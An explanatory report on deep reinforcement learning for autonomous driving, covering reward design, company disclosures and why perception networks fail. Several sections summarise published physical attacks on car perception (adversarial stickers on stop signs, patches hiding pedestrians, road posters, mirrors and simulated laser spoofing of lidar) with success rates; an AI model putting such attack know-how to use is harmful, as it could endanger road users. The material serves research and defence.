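# Safety risks of deep reinforcement learning in autonomous driving and the role of perception networks

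## How deep reinforcement learning drives a car

Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a neural network to make a series of decisions by trial and reward. The network produces an action, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In autonomous driving, the actions are steering, braking and accelerating, and most of the trials happen in a simulator, where crashes cause no physical harm.

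The trained network, which researchers call the policy, gets its information about the road only through a perception network, a deep neural network that turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into objects, maps or internal features. Perception networks make mistakes in ordinary traffic, and an attacker can cause them with an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the input designed to produce an error. When the policy acts on a mistake, its action changes what the sensors detect next.

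### State, observation and reward on one street

A car on a city street approaches a parked van, and a pedestrian standing behind the van may step out. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) defines the state as the set of values that describe the environment at one moment. In this example, those values are the positions and speeds of the car, the van and the pedestrian. The observation is what the policy receives about the state through the sensors, and it may differ from the actual state. The policy is the function that maps an observation to an action, which is the car's next move. The reward is a number that scores the result.

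A developer guide from NVIDIA, which sells computers and software for autonomous cars, gives a specific reward function for simulated driving. Progress has a weight of +1, a collision −10, leaving the road −5, and distance from a reference path −0.01. NVIDIA's engineers recommend starting with a reward this simple and adding terms after watching how the car fails.

A good driver gives up some progress now to avoid a crash later, so training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over time. A factor γ between 0 and 1 discounts the later ones:

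Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

As an illustration, we can apply two of NVIDIA's weights to the street with the van, using one step per second and γ = 0.9, although NVIDIA's recipe scores whole simulated drives. If the road is clear and the car keeps its speed, it earns 1 every second, for a return of 10. If the pedestrian steps out and the car hits them in the third second, the return is 1 + 0.9 − 8.1 = −6.2. If the car stops for three seconds and then drives on, the return is about 7.3, whether or not a pedestrian was there.

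With these numbers, braking is the better action once the chance of a collision passes roughly 17 per cent. If the true chance is 40 per cent but the perception network's output implies 5 per cent, a policy that is working correctly will still keep the car's speed. The choice of reward also matters, because a policy that accepts a 16 per cent chance of hitting someone is very dangerous. Raising the collision penalty from 10 to 1,000 lowers the threshold to about 0.3 per cent, but the car then brakes for every faint false alarm, and the perception network has to distinguish between very small probabilities.

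The value function gives the expected return from a state if the car keeps following its policy. The Q-function gives the expected return from taking a particular action in that state. Some algorithms train a network to estimate the Q-function and then pick the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the policy directly. Demontis and colleagues point out that backgammon has about 10²⁰ states and driving usually has infinitely many, which is too many to list in a table. Deep reinforcement learning therefore uses a neural network to generalise from the situations in its training to similar ones. This can cause errors, because two scenes that a network treats as similar may call for opposite actions.

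Driving is also partially observed, meaning that the car's sensors don't capture everything that matters. The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the next step. But a single camera image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, a van can block the view of the pavement, and no sensor measures whether the driver ahead intends to turn. Engineers recover part of the missing information by giving the model a short history of recent frames. The early models in NVIDIA's Alpamayo family, which the company publishes for developers, take four frames from each camera, covering 0.4 seconds, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026). Four frames are enough to estimate how fast a visible pedestrian is walking, but they don't help with a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

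### Labels, rewards and loops

Supervised learning trains a network on examples with known correct answers and scores each example separately. For example, an annotator draws a box around a pedestrian, the network predicts a box, and the training algorithm reduces the difference between the two. A bad prediction on one image does not change the next image. Behaviour cloning applies this procedure to driving, with recorded scenes as the inputs and the expert driver's actions as the correct answers.

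Sequential learning trains a system to make a chain of decisions in which each action changes the later inputs. The main case here is reinforcement learning, where nobody gives the algorithm the correct action. It learns from rewards, which may arrive seconds after the actions that earned them, so it has to assign credit and blame to earlier actions in the chain.

Testing has the same divide. In an open-loop test, engineers replay recorded data and compare the policy's output with what the human driver did. If the policy steers towards the kerb, the next recorded frame still shows the car in the middle of its lane. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what happens next, so the car ends up at the kerb. NVIDIA's engineers also use both terms for training. NVIDIA says it adds reinforcement learning because developers train most large driving models in open loop and then deploy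 them in closed loop, where small errors can compound.

Open-loop and closed-loop scores don't improve at the same rate. Between the first Alpamayo model and version 1.5, the open-loop error (the average distance between the recorded path and the best of six predicted ones) fell by a quarter, from 1.22 to 0.916 metres, while the closed-loop score nearly doubled, from 0.73 to 1.37. Between version 1.5 and the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super, the open-loop error barely changed, at 0.911 metres. The closed-loop score rose to 1.50, though the error margins for the two models overlap. These are NVIDIA's own measurements, and they are a reason to be careful with any safety claim based only on recorded data.

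### Three designs

**A DRL planner behind separate perception.** Demontis and colleagues divide driving software into perception, planning and control, and in this design DRL does only the planning. Engineers first train the perception network on labelled images and lidar scans. The network then outputs a list of objects for the planner, with entries such as "pedestrian, 14 metres ahead, walking left". The planner learns from rewards how to respond to these objects.

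A perception error reaches the planner as a wrong or missing entry in its list of objects, and the planner has little to correct it with because it never receives the pixels. Training in a simulator that supplies a perfect list can hide this problem until the car is on a real street, where the planner first has to handle a missing pedestrian. The list also omits anything its designers didn't create a field for. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, says that nobody can simply enumerate the variables a good driver needs. For example, the direction of a pedestrian's gaze might matter, but a list of boxes and speeds doesn't include it. The advantage of the list is that engineers can read it. After a near miss, they can compare it with the camera footage to find out whether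 perception or planning failed.

**A policy from images to controls.** In this design, one network takes in camera images and outputs steering and speed. Its early layers form an encoder, which compresses the images into features, and its later layers turn those features into an action. The purest version uses no labels and trains the whole network, including the encoder, on reward alone.

Errors are harder to locate in this design because the encoder outputs a row of numbers instead of a readable list of objects. The numbers for "pavement with a pedestrian" may be too close to those for "empty pavement" for the later layers to tell them apart. Engineers can see that the car failed to brake, but the cause could be in the features or in the policy's response to them. Some developers train the encoder on labels first, then use reward to train only the layers that choose the action. The encoder's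 errors then come from supervised learning, as they do with a separate perception network, but its output is still not a readable list.

Alpamayo 2 Super, a model with 34 billion parameters, learns mostly through supervised training on recorded drives and written explanations of driving decisions. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the result. NVIDIA reports training data of roughly 115,000 hours of driving video and 3.7 million explanations. The model encodes the video, generates a short text about why a manoeuvre makes sense, and then produces a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds.

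Cao Xudong, chief executive of the Chinese driving-software supplier Momenta, gave a practical reason for that order in an interview in Sina's *物理AI时代,曹旭东:Momenta希望和中国AI公司打造东方硅谷* (2026). He argued that data from customers' cars can teach a model how the physical world behaves but contain more bad driving than good, so a later stage has to align the model with good driving. A perception error in such a model enters through the features learned in pretraining and passes into both the path and the explanation. The explanation may help engineers trace the fault, but NVIDIA uses part of its reinforcement learning to make the explanation and the path agree, which suggests that they don't always agree without it.

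### What companies have disclosed

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes the software in the company's driverless taxis. A sensor-fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces both recognisable objects and learned features. A second network, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. A decoder uses the output of both networks to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. A separate onboard layer then checks that path. The system is a hybrid of the designs above because it passes on both the readable objects and the richer learned features.

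Waymo says that it trains the driving model in simulation with rewards and penalties. It also says that software flags poor driving from the real fleet, and engineers turn improved versions of those moments into training data. Large "teacher" models are then used to train smaller "student" models that fit in the car. Waymo doesn't say how much of the final behaviour comes from reward, or whether the reward signal reaches the encoder, which would matter a good deal for perception. The architecture allows training signals to flow back to the encoder, and Understanding AI describes them doing so, but its example is imitation learning, in which the model receives "positive reinforcement" when the decoder matches a recorded action.

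Tesla has disclosed less, though its statements fit the same pattern. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page on regulatory approval for its driver-assistance system FSD (Supervised), describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". In April 2026 Electrek published Tesla's release notes for version 14.3, which list an upgrade to the "Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage" of training. The fuller notes in TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update* attribute better handling of small animals to harder training examples and added rewards for "proactive safety". They don't specify whether the network had been failing to detect the animals or detecting them and reacting badly.

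Momenta makes stronger claims for reinforcement learning. In April 2025 Cao was still crediting imitation learning for the company's success with carmakers, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Six major carmakers signed up to Momenta technology* (2025). ChinaEVHome's *Momenta Delivers In-House BMC 7X Chip for Vehicle Deployment* (2025) reports that R6, a model based on reinforcement learning, went into production that August. On 25 April 2026 Momenta (2026) announced that its successor, R7, had "entered mass production for the first time". But in its stock-exchange filing of 31 August, *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the company wrote that R7 "will be deployed" in mass-produced vehicles from the third quarter. The filing is the more reliable source. Over a million cars carry some Momenta system, but that figure covers every version and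 doesn't show how many run R7.

Momenta trains R7 in three layers. It pretrains a world model, a network that predicts how the surroundings will change, on recorded driving, then uses that model as a simulator and runs reinforcement learning inside it. Momenta reports improvements over R6 of "up to approximately 25 times" in certain safety scenarios on internal tests, but it doesn't specify the scenarios or the measure, so the figure is weak evidence. Demontis and colleagues warn that a learned model of the environment can diverge from the real one, and that traffic may be too complex to model explicitly. A policy trained inside such a model can learn behavior that earns rewards only there.

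NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026) presents Alpamayo 2 Super as refined by reinforcement learning, alongside AlpaGym, an open tool that trains driving models on the consequences of their own actions in simulation. But as of August 2026 AlpaGym supported only Alpamayo 1.5, and NVIDIA describes the reinforcement-learning stage of Alpamayo's training as improving the quality of the written reasoning and its consistency with the path. The label "RL post-trained" is therefore weak evidence that Alpamayo 2 Super learned from simulated crashes. Alpamayo 2 Super is a teacher model that runs in the data centre, not in cars. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with smaller models derived from the Alpamayo family around late 2026 or early 2027.

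No commercial car is known to use a driving policy learned purely by DRL. Waymo, Tesla, Momenta and NVIDIA all combine reward-based training with pretraining or imitation. The closest to an exception is Pony.ai, a robotaxi operator that describes driving as "a reinforcement learning problem" in *The Evolution of Pony.ai’s World Model*. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company claims that its PonyWorld software is a full reinforcement-learning training system already in use across its driverless fleet. Such a system could still start from a policy that copied human drivers, so the claim doesn't establish that Pony.ai's policy learned purely by DRL. For now, simulator experiments on purely reward-trained policies apply to commercial cars only by analogy, and how close the analogy is depends on details that the companies don't disclose.

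All these systems use a deep network to process sensor data, and the car acts on the output several times a second. In the example of the street with the parked van, a detector trained only on labels could also miss the pedestrian, so that part of the risk comes from the network. But a car that misses the pedestrian may then speed up and move closer to the van. It has to make its next decision using an image taken from a worse position, with less time left to brake. The danger therefore comes partly from the network's mistakes and partly from acting on them in sequence.

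## Why perception networks make confident mistakes

A perception network trained on labels gives each box it predicts a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, until the average error over the training examples is low. The error on a particular image can still be very large.

*AdROD* (2026), a paper on defending detectors, counts an attack as successful if the detector misses the object, gives it the wrong class or puts its box in the wrong place. Researchers measure placement by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the box puts a pedestrian on the pavement when the person is in the road, a planner may ignore them.

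Research on these failures points to four main causes: sensitivity to small, deliberately chosen changes to the input, conditions missing from the training data, reliance on cues that merely correlate with the label, and confidence scores that don't match accuracy. They overlap, and a single mistake can involve several.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of why an adversarial perturbation can be so small. Take a unit that multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. Now change each input by a small amount ηᵢ, no larger than ε. The output moves by Σwᵢηᵢ. This sum is largest when every change has size ε and the same sign as its weight, because then no term cancels another:

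Σwᵢηᵢ = εΣ|wᵢ| = εmn

Here n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The effect on the output grows with n, even though the limit ε on each change stays the same.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01 and that each input may change by 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary digital image and too small for a person to notice. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the output moves by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel. Their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so the output moves by about 388 × 0.01 × 1/255, or 0.015.

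Many classifiers convert an output z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An output of 2.95 means a 95 per cent chance that a pedestrian is present. Lowering it by 5.9 gives −2.95, or 5 per cent, while the random change moves the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For the car approaching the parked van, braking was the better action above a collision risk of roughly 17 per cent, so a drop from 95 to 5 per cent could easily decide whether the car stops.

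Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. They changed images of handwritten digits by much more, a quarter of the brightness range, but people could still read them. A type of network that normally misread about 1 per cent of digits misread 89.4 per cent of the changed ones, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, as expected from the cancelling argument.

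*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The researchers altered the part of recorded video showing the car ahead and measured the effect on the network's distance estimate. When that car was within 20 metres, random noise produced an average error of 0.30 metres, and the most damaging chosen change produced 34.45 metres. Beyond 20 metres, the chosen change produced errors of 8 to 9 metres. Chen and colleagues suggest that closer cars are more exposed because they fill more of the image. This fits the formula, since the attacker then controls more inputs.

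In their stop-sign test, by contrast, random noise did more harm than the attack that had most damaged the distance estimates. A YOLOv8 detector found 63 per cent of the signs under random noise and 89 per cent under that attack. Chen and colleagues link the attack's weak result to a simplified task in which the detector had only one class of object to find. So a deliberately chosen change doesn't always do more harm than noise, and a ranking of attacks from one perception task may not hold for another.

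Direct evidence also contradicts a strict version of the linear account. Many networks are piecewise linear: they act as one linear function within a region of possible inputs and as a different one in the next region. If the account were exactly right, an image and its altered copy would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that the network's behaviour is less linear along the direction of the alteration than along a random one. The formula still explains how many small changes can add up to a large one, but it doesn't fully describe what happens inside a deep network.

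### Predictive features that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature f as any number computed from an image x. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. A useful feature is also robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst small change δ that an adversary can make to the image, so that the average of the minimum of y·f(x + δ) stays above zero. Ordinary training selects only for usefulness, so if a pattern too faint for people to perceive predicts the label, a network will rely on it as readily as on an animal's ears or tail.

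To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images very slightly so that a standard classifier assigned them to a different class. For example, a picture of a dog still looked like a dog to a person, but the classifier now identified it as a cat. The researchers labelled each image with its new class, which looked wrong to a person, and trained a new network on these images. The new network classified unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, with 63.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing.

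In that experiment the new labels were random, and some of the accuracy could have come from traces of visible features. A harder version always replaced a given class with the same other class, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. The invisible patterns must therefore carry information about the class, at least for this kind of training.

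How much of the problem fragile features explain is still disputed. Ilyas and colleagues themselves say that adversarial examples may have other causes too. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that don't rely on such features and seem to come from blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, in which a network should be able to learn good general representations from fragile features alone if they are as useful as ordinary ones. It concludes that adversarial examples are not real features.

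The dispute matters for driving because the two explanations suggest different remedies. A second network with different weights offers some protection if the weakness belongs to one set of weights, but two networks trained on similar roads are likely to share a weakness that comes from features in the data. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xue, 2026) reports printed patterns that also worked against detectors they were not designed for, in both digital and real-world tests. This gives reason to doubt that a second camera network will fail independently of the first. An encoder trained by reward could have the same weakness, since it too can use any signal that raises its score.

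### From altered signs to hidden pedestrians

An attacker on a street usually can't edit the car's digital images, so *AdROD* assumes that the attacker can only put a visible pattern on or near an object, or project one onto it. The pattern has to work from changing distances and angles, even after printing and photographing it have removed some of its detail.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) gave early evidence that this was possible in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it "speed limit 45". The classifier gave that label in photographs from all 15 combinations of distance and angle they tested. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving towards it from about 75 metres away, at up to 20 miles per hour. The classifier gave the intended wrong answer in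 84.8 per cent of the sampled frames, but classified an unaltered sign correctly in every frame. A second classifier, attacked with its own stickers, gave the intended wrong answer in 80 per cent of the still photographs and 87.5 per cent of the video frames.

These conditions favoured the attacker, because the researchers had built both classifiers themselves, had white-box access to them, and cropped every image by hand to show the sign. With looser, partly random cropping, one classifier produced the attacker's intended label in 70 per cent of cases and the other in 60 per cent, though both were wrong in at least 90 per cent.

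A car also has to find the sign before it can classify it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that Lu and colleagues tested the altered signs on the leading detectors of the time, and the stickers didn't fool them. Eykholt's team later reported using an improved method to fool a detector. All of these tests were on research networks, not on the sign recognition in cars on sale.

More recent work covers more kinds of object. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) misled classifiers on many US road signs using one sticker design in the same position on each sign, but the tests used Street View images rather than physical signs. In a physical test in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian stood still, facing the car and holding a sheet of paper. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank,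 but missed them completely when it had a pattern on it. The car, camera and pedestrian were the same in both recordings, but the researchers say they couldn't fully control the light, the weather or the exact positions. The pedestrian also kept the pattern in full view of the camera, which someone crossing the road would not do.

A false object can be dangerous too, since it may cause a car to brake hard in traffic. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025), a printed poster on the road made a camera-based detector report an object that wasn't there. The effect was strongest when the poster was 9 to 10 metres away. From farther away the poster filled too little of the image, and from closer up part of it could fall outside the frame. At 50 kilometres per hour, the effect would peak about 0.7 seconds before the car reached the poster. The researchers had trained the detector for their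 own camera, and the same poster might not work on a different car.

### Lidar and the pasted car

Lidar measures shape directly, so paint and stickers affect it less, but attackers can interfere with its laser pulses. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to redirect the pulses. In controlled real-world tests, the mirrors created phantom obstacles and hid real ones, without electronics or access to the car.

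*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on a much larger scale, though in simulation. Using 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from the Waymo Open Dataset, the researchers simulated a laser device near the car that either added points in the shape of a vehicle or erased the reflections from a real one. This is a black-box attack because it doesn't require knowing the network's parameters. A phantom vehicle counted as accepted if the detector drew a box around it with an IoU of at least 0.7, and a real vehicle counted as missed if no box reached that overlap.

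The table shows five of the detectors. Accuracy is mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. The phantom columns show results for the densest phantoms, fixed to one spot on the road. The last column shows results with about 90 per cent of the points erased in a 60-degree sector around a vehicle.

| Detector | Scans used | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy with phantoms | Phantoms accepted | Real vehicles missed |
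|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 65.2 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (camera and lidar) | 1 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 37% | 68% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 74.1 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

The more accurate detectors were better at finding vehicles with erased points but worse at rejecting phantoms. CenterPoint is the clearest example. Using four scans instead of one raised its accuracy and reduced the share of missed vehicles from 77 to 59 per cent, but raised the share of accepted phantoms from 32 to 45 per cent. When the simulation erased every point in a 20-degree sector, each of the nine detectors missed at least 94 per cent of the targets.

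Zhang and colleagues trace the phantom problem to a common training method. To give a detector more examples, engineers copy the lidar points of a car from one scan and paste them into another. A real car blocks the laser, so the scan should contain no reflections from directly behind it. A pasted car can have reflections behind it, but the detector is still trained to label it a car. The detector can therefore learn that a car-shaped cluster of points is enough to identify a car. That cue matches the label "car" throughout training but becomes unreliable once someone can add false points to the scan.

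The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Zhang and colleagues gave one detector a memory of which parts of the scene were occupied, expecting it to help if poor use of earlier scans was causing the mistakes. The memory helped with erased vehicles, but in most settings it increased the share of phantoms the detector accepted, by up to 6 percentage points. Retraining the same detectors without pasted cars would be a more direct test.

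Longer histories also gave less protection than expected, because the detector relies mostly on the latest scan. A single bad scan can still hide a vehicle. When the simulation erased a vehicle from the current scan only, the miss rate of four-scan CenterPoint rose from zero to about 47 per cent. The detector recovers quickly after an attack, with a miss rate of only about 15 per cent when the current scan was clean again but the three earlier ones were still corrupted.

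### Weather, dirt and rare objects

Snow, fog or dirt on a lens can cause distribution shift without any attacker by producing data unlike anything in training, and the network still outputs bounding boxes and confidence scores. Researchers usually measure the effect by adding artificial damage to recorded data. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes one such test set, KITTI-C, as having 27 types of damage at five levels of severity. Its model was trained on clean data and tested on KITTI-C.

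Combining sensors helps, but adding another doesn't always improve detection. *MambaFusion* (2026), which combines cameras and lidar, reports an average accuracy of 68.5 mAP over 20 types of damage, a relative loss of 8.55 per cent. *RAF* (2026) found that adding lidar to a camera-and-radar model raised its bird's-eye-view accuracy in bad weather from 41.5 to 66.4. Adding a camera to models with lidar and radar helped in normal weather but sometimes made them worse in bad weather. For one version, the accuracy of the three-dimensional boxes fell in five of seven weather conditions, probably because the model kept using a camera image that snow or water had partly covered.

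Which sensor matters most depends on which sensors a model combines. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) found that models with cameras and lidar lost more accuracy from damaged lidar data than from damaged images. Models with cameras and radar are more vulnerable to camera disturbances. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on recorded drives, applying eight kinds of camera disturbance and three kinds of radar disturbance to one sensor at a time.

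Light motion blur cut the accuracy of CRN, an object detector, from 0.473 to 0.407 on a scale of 0 to 1, and heavy blur cut it to 0.354. The average error of a depth-estimation model rose to 3.5 times its normal size with light blur and about five times with heavy blur. In contrast, removing 70 per cent of the radar points reduced CRN's accuracy by less than 3 per cent.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that bad radar data does little harm because object detectors of this kind often propose objects from the camera image first and then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This discards false radar points, but it may also discard true ones from a pedestrian the camera missed, so radar may help little when the camera fails. Blur isn't a worst case, because Zhou and colleagues didn't tune it to the models, and a dirty or shaking camera can produce something similar by accident.

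Rare objects are a different kind of shift because the training data contain them, but too few to affect training much. Eykholt and colleagues had a US dataset with 47 types of road sign, but the counts were so uneven that they trained their main classifier on only the 17 most common. That classifier cannot correctly label the other 30. Even if rare objects stay in the dataset, a detector can miss them with little effect on its overall detection rate. If one object in a thousand is a person in a wheelchair, missing all of them lowers that rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

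### Why the confidence score doesn't help much

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match its accuracy, so that about 90 per cent of the detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. A planner needs calibrated scores to weigh the chance of a pedestrian against the disadvantages of stopping. But the network computes the score from its output, so an error that changes the output also changes the score. In the worked example above, the change that reduced the chance of a pedestrian from 95 per cent to 5 per cent also produced a 95 per cent confidence that the road was clear.

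Engineers could set the planner to ignore any detection with a score below 0.7, but for most of the nine detectors, at least a fifth of the accepted lidar phantoms would pass that filter. One detector, PHiM, gave most of its phantoms scores below 0.4 when they moved along with the car, so the filter would work well in that case. But it would also remove real pedestrians with low scores, who may well include a child in fog.

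A missed object is even harder to handle, because it often has no confidence score. In the test with the sheet of paper, the planner would have received a scene with an empty road, without even an uncertain pedestrian detection to make it more cautious.

Training on adversarial examples reduces the number of errors but doesn't necessarily make the confidence scores accurate. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, the error rate under attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, but the average confidence on the remaining mistakes was still 81.4 per cent. Good calibration on ordinary data is also measured as an average, so a detector whose scores are accurate in sunshine can still be far too confident in snow.

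### What average accuracy leaves out

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the examples, E[L(x, y)], where L measures how wrong the network is on input x with correct answer y. Resistance to attack depends on E[max L(x + δ, y)], the average loss when each input is altered by the permitted change δ that increases its loss the most. Training can lower the ordinary average loss without making the network any more resistant to attack.

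More ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the difference. If each of the 150,528 inputs in the worked example can move up or down by one step, a single image has 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ altered versions. Nearly all of them shift the output by a few hundredths at most. The worst one shifts it by 5.9, 388 times the typical amount. Random sampling would essentially never find that version, but an attacker can search for it directly.

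Standard scores can hide frequent failures. MSF-8f accepted 54 per cent of the phantoms in the hardest setting, yet its accuracy fell only from 74.4 to 74.1, because each phantom is just one of many objects that count towards the score. For safety, a phantom 15 metres ahead in the car's own lane matters far more than dozens of correctly detected parked cars. Weather benchmarks that average over types and severities have a similar weakness, since good results in light rain can offset a failure in heavy snow.

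Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, found that recent lidar detectors are as vulnerable to adversarial attack as older ones, despite progress on ordinary benchmarks. They want benchmarks to score robustness as well as accuracy, so that developers have a reason to improve both.

Any such score depends on its threat model, the assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. *AdROD* separates a weak attacker, who prepares a pattern against an undefended detector, from a strong one, who knows everything about the defence except the random numbers it draws while running. A defence that stops the weak attacker may fail against the strong one. Results from digital attacks with full access to the network can exaggerate the danger from a printed pattern at a junction. Zhang and colleagues ranked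 detectors using simulated lidar attacks, and they say that tests with real laser equipment still have to confirm the ranking.

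## How training by reward shapes what the network sees

The detectors in those tests learned from labels. In a policy that turns camera images directly into steering and speed, the encoder can learn from reward instead, without any images labeled as containing pedestrians. It then learns to pick out a pedestrian only if doing so raises the return.

### One number for a chain of actions

In semantic segmentation, a common labelled task, every pixel has a class such as "road" or "pedestrian", so an image of 288 by 288 pixels comes with 82,944 correct answers. A reward is only one number per step, and it doesn't show which pixels mattered.

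Because rewards can arrive late, training algorithms have to spread each one over earlier actions. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, use a common method for a driving policy whose actions each cover half a second. Part of the network estimates V(s), the expected return from state s. After each step, the algorithm calculates how much better or worse things went than the estimate implied:

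δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

An action's score is a weighted sum of this error and the later ones. The number λ, between 0 and 1, makes distant errors count for less:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose γλ is 0.85 and the car hits a pedestrian in a collision that the value estimate did not predict, which produces an error of −10. The action four steps earlier, two seconds before the crash, gets a score of 0.85⁴ × −10, or about −5.2. Harmless steering corrections in those two seconds get similar scores, and training needs many more drives to separate them from the failure to brake.

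The network estimates value from the same features it uses to choose actions. If those features don't distinguish a street with a pedestrian from an empty one, the estimate stays high until the car hits the pedestrian, and the collision is the only sign of the error.

Unlike a fixed labelled dataset, the training images also change as the policy changes, because they come only from the places the car drives to in the simulator. Early on, these may be mostly kerbs and walls. Later, when the car rarely gets close to a pedestrian, training has few chances to correct the network's mistakes about what one looks like.

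Training by reward only reinforces features that affect the reward, so the encoder may drop the rest. Dropping the shape of the clouds does no harm, but the encoder may also drop something that happened not to matter in training, such as the direction of a pedestrian's gaze.

### Cues that go along with progress

An encoder can also keep the wrong features. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, with a reward for moving forward, and tested it on 11 new levels. Maps of the pixels that most affected its decisions highlighted the timer in the corner and background objects such as clouds, which change steadily as the character advances and so predict progress. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points.

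When the researchers covered the scoreboard during training, the average score on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the improvement is probably real. But both scores were still far below 5,000, which suggests the timer explains only a small part of the gap.

Song and colleagues describe an observation as a combination of f(s), features that mean the same thing in every level, and g(s), features such as textures that differ between levels. In a simple linear version with a single training level, the correct action can follow from either set, and so can any mixture of the two:

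action = α × (action computed from f) + (1 − α) × (action computed from g)

Every value of α gives the same score in training, but the part computed from g is wrong in a new level. The researchers showed that ordinary gradient training can't remove that part in a one-step version of the problem. In their longer simulations, the gap between training and test scores grew roughly with the square root of the number of background features, though deeper and wider networks narrowed it.

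Driving images contain a lot of background, and a car trained in one simulated town could learn to brake at a particular billboard because the billboard stands just before a junction. It would do well in that town but fail to slow down at junctions without a billboard. Networks trained on labels also pick up accidental cues, as the lidar detectors trained on pasted cars appear to have done. Reward gives the network less guidance than a label that identifies the object, because it reinforces any cue that goes along with progress.

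### Twelve days against fourteen hours

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source simulator of city streets and contains the best-known early comparison of driving policies trained by reward with those trained by imitation. The simulator became a standard place to test such policies, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use it.

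The imitation policy learned from about 14 hours of human driving, and the reinforcement learner from 10 million simulation steps, or roughly 12 days of non-stop driving. Both trained in one town in four kinds of weather and were then tested in a second town and in new weather. The table shows the percentage of trips completed within the time limit.

| Task | Imitation, training conditions | Imitation, new town | Imitation, new weather | Reward, training conditions | Reward, new town | Reward, new weather |
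|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 95 | 97 | 98 | 89 | 74 | 86 |
| One turn | 89 | 59 | 90 | 34 | 12 | 16 |
| Full route, empty streets | 86 | 40 | 84 | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| Full route with traffic | 83 | 38 | 82 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Both policies had trouble in the new town, which used different textures and 3D models. New weather barely affected the imitation policy but halved the reinforcement learner's success on routes with one turn.

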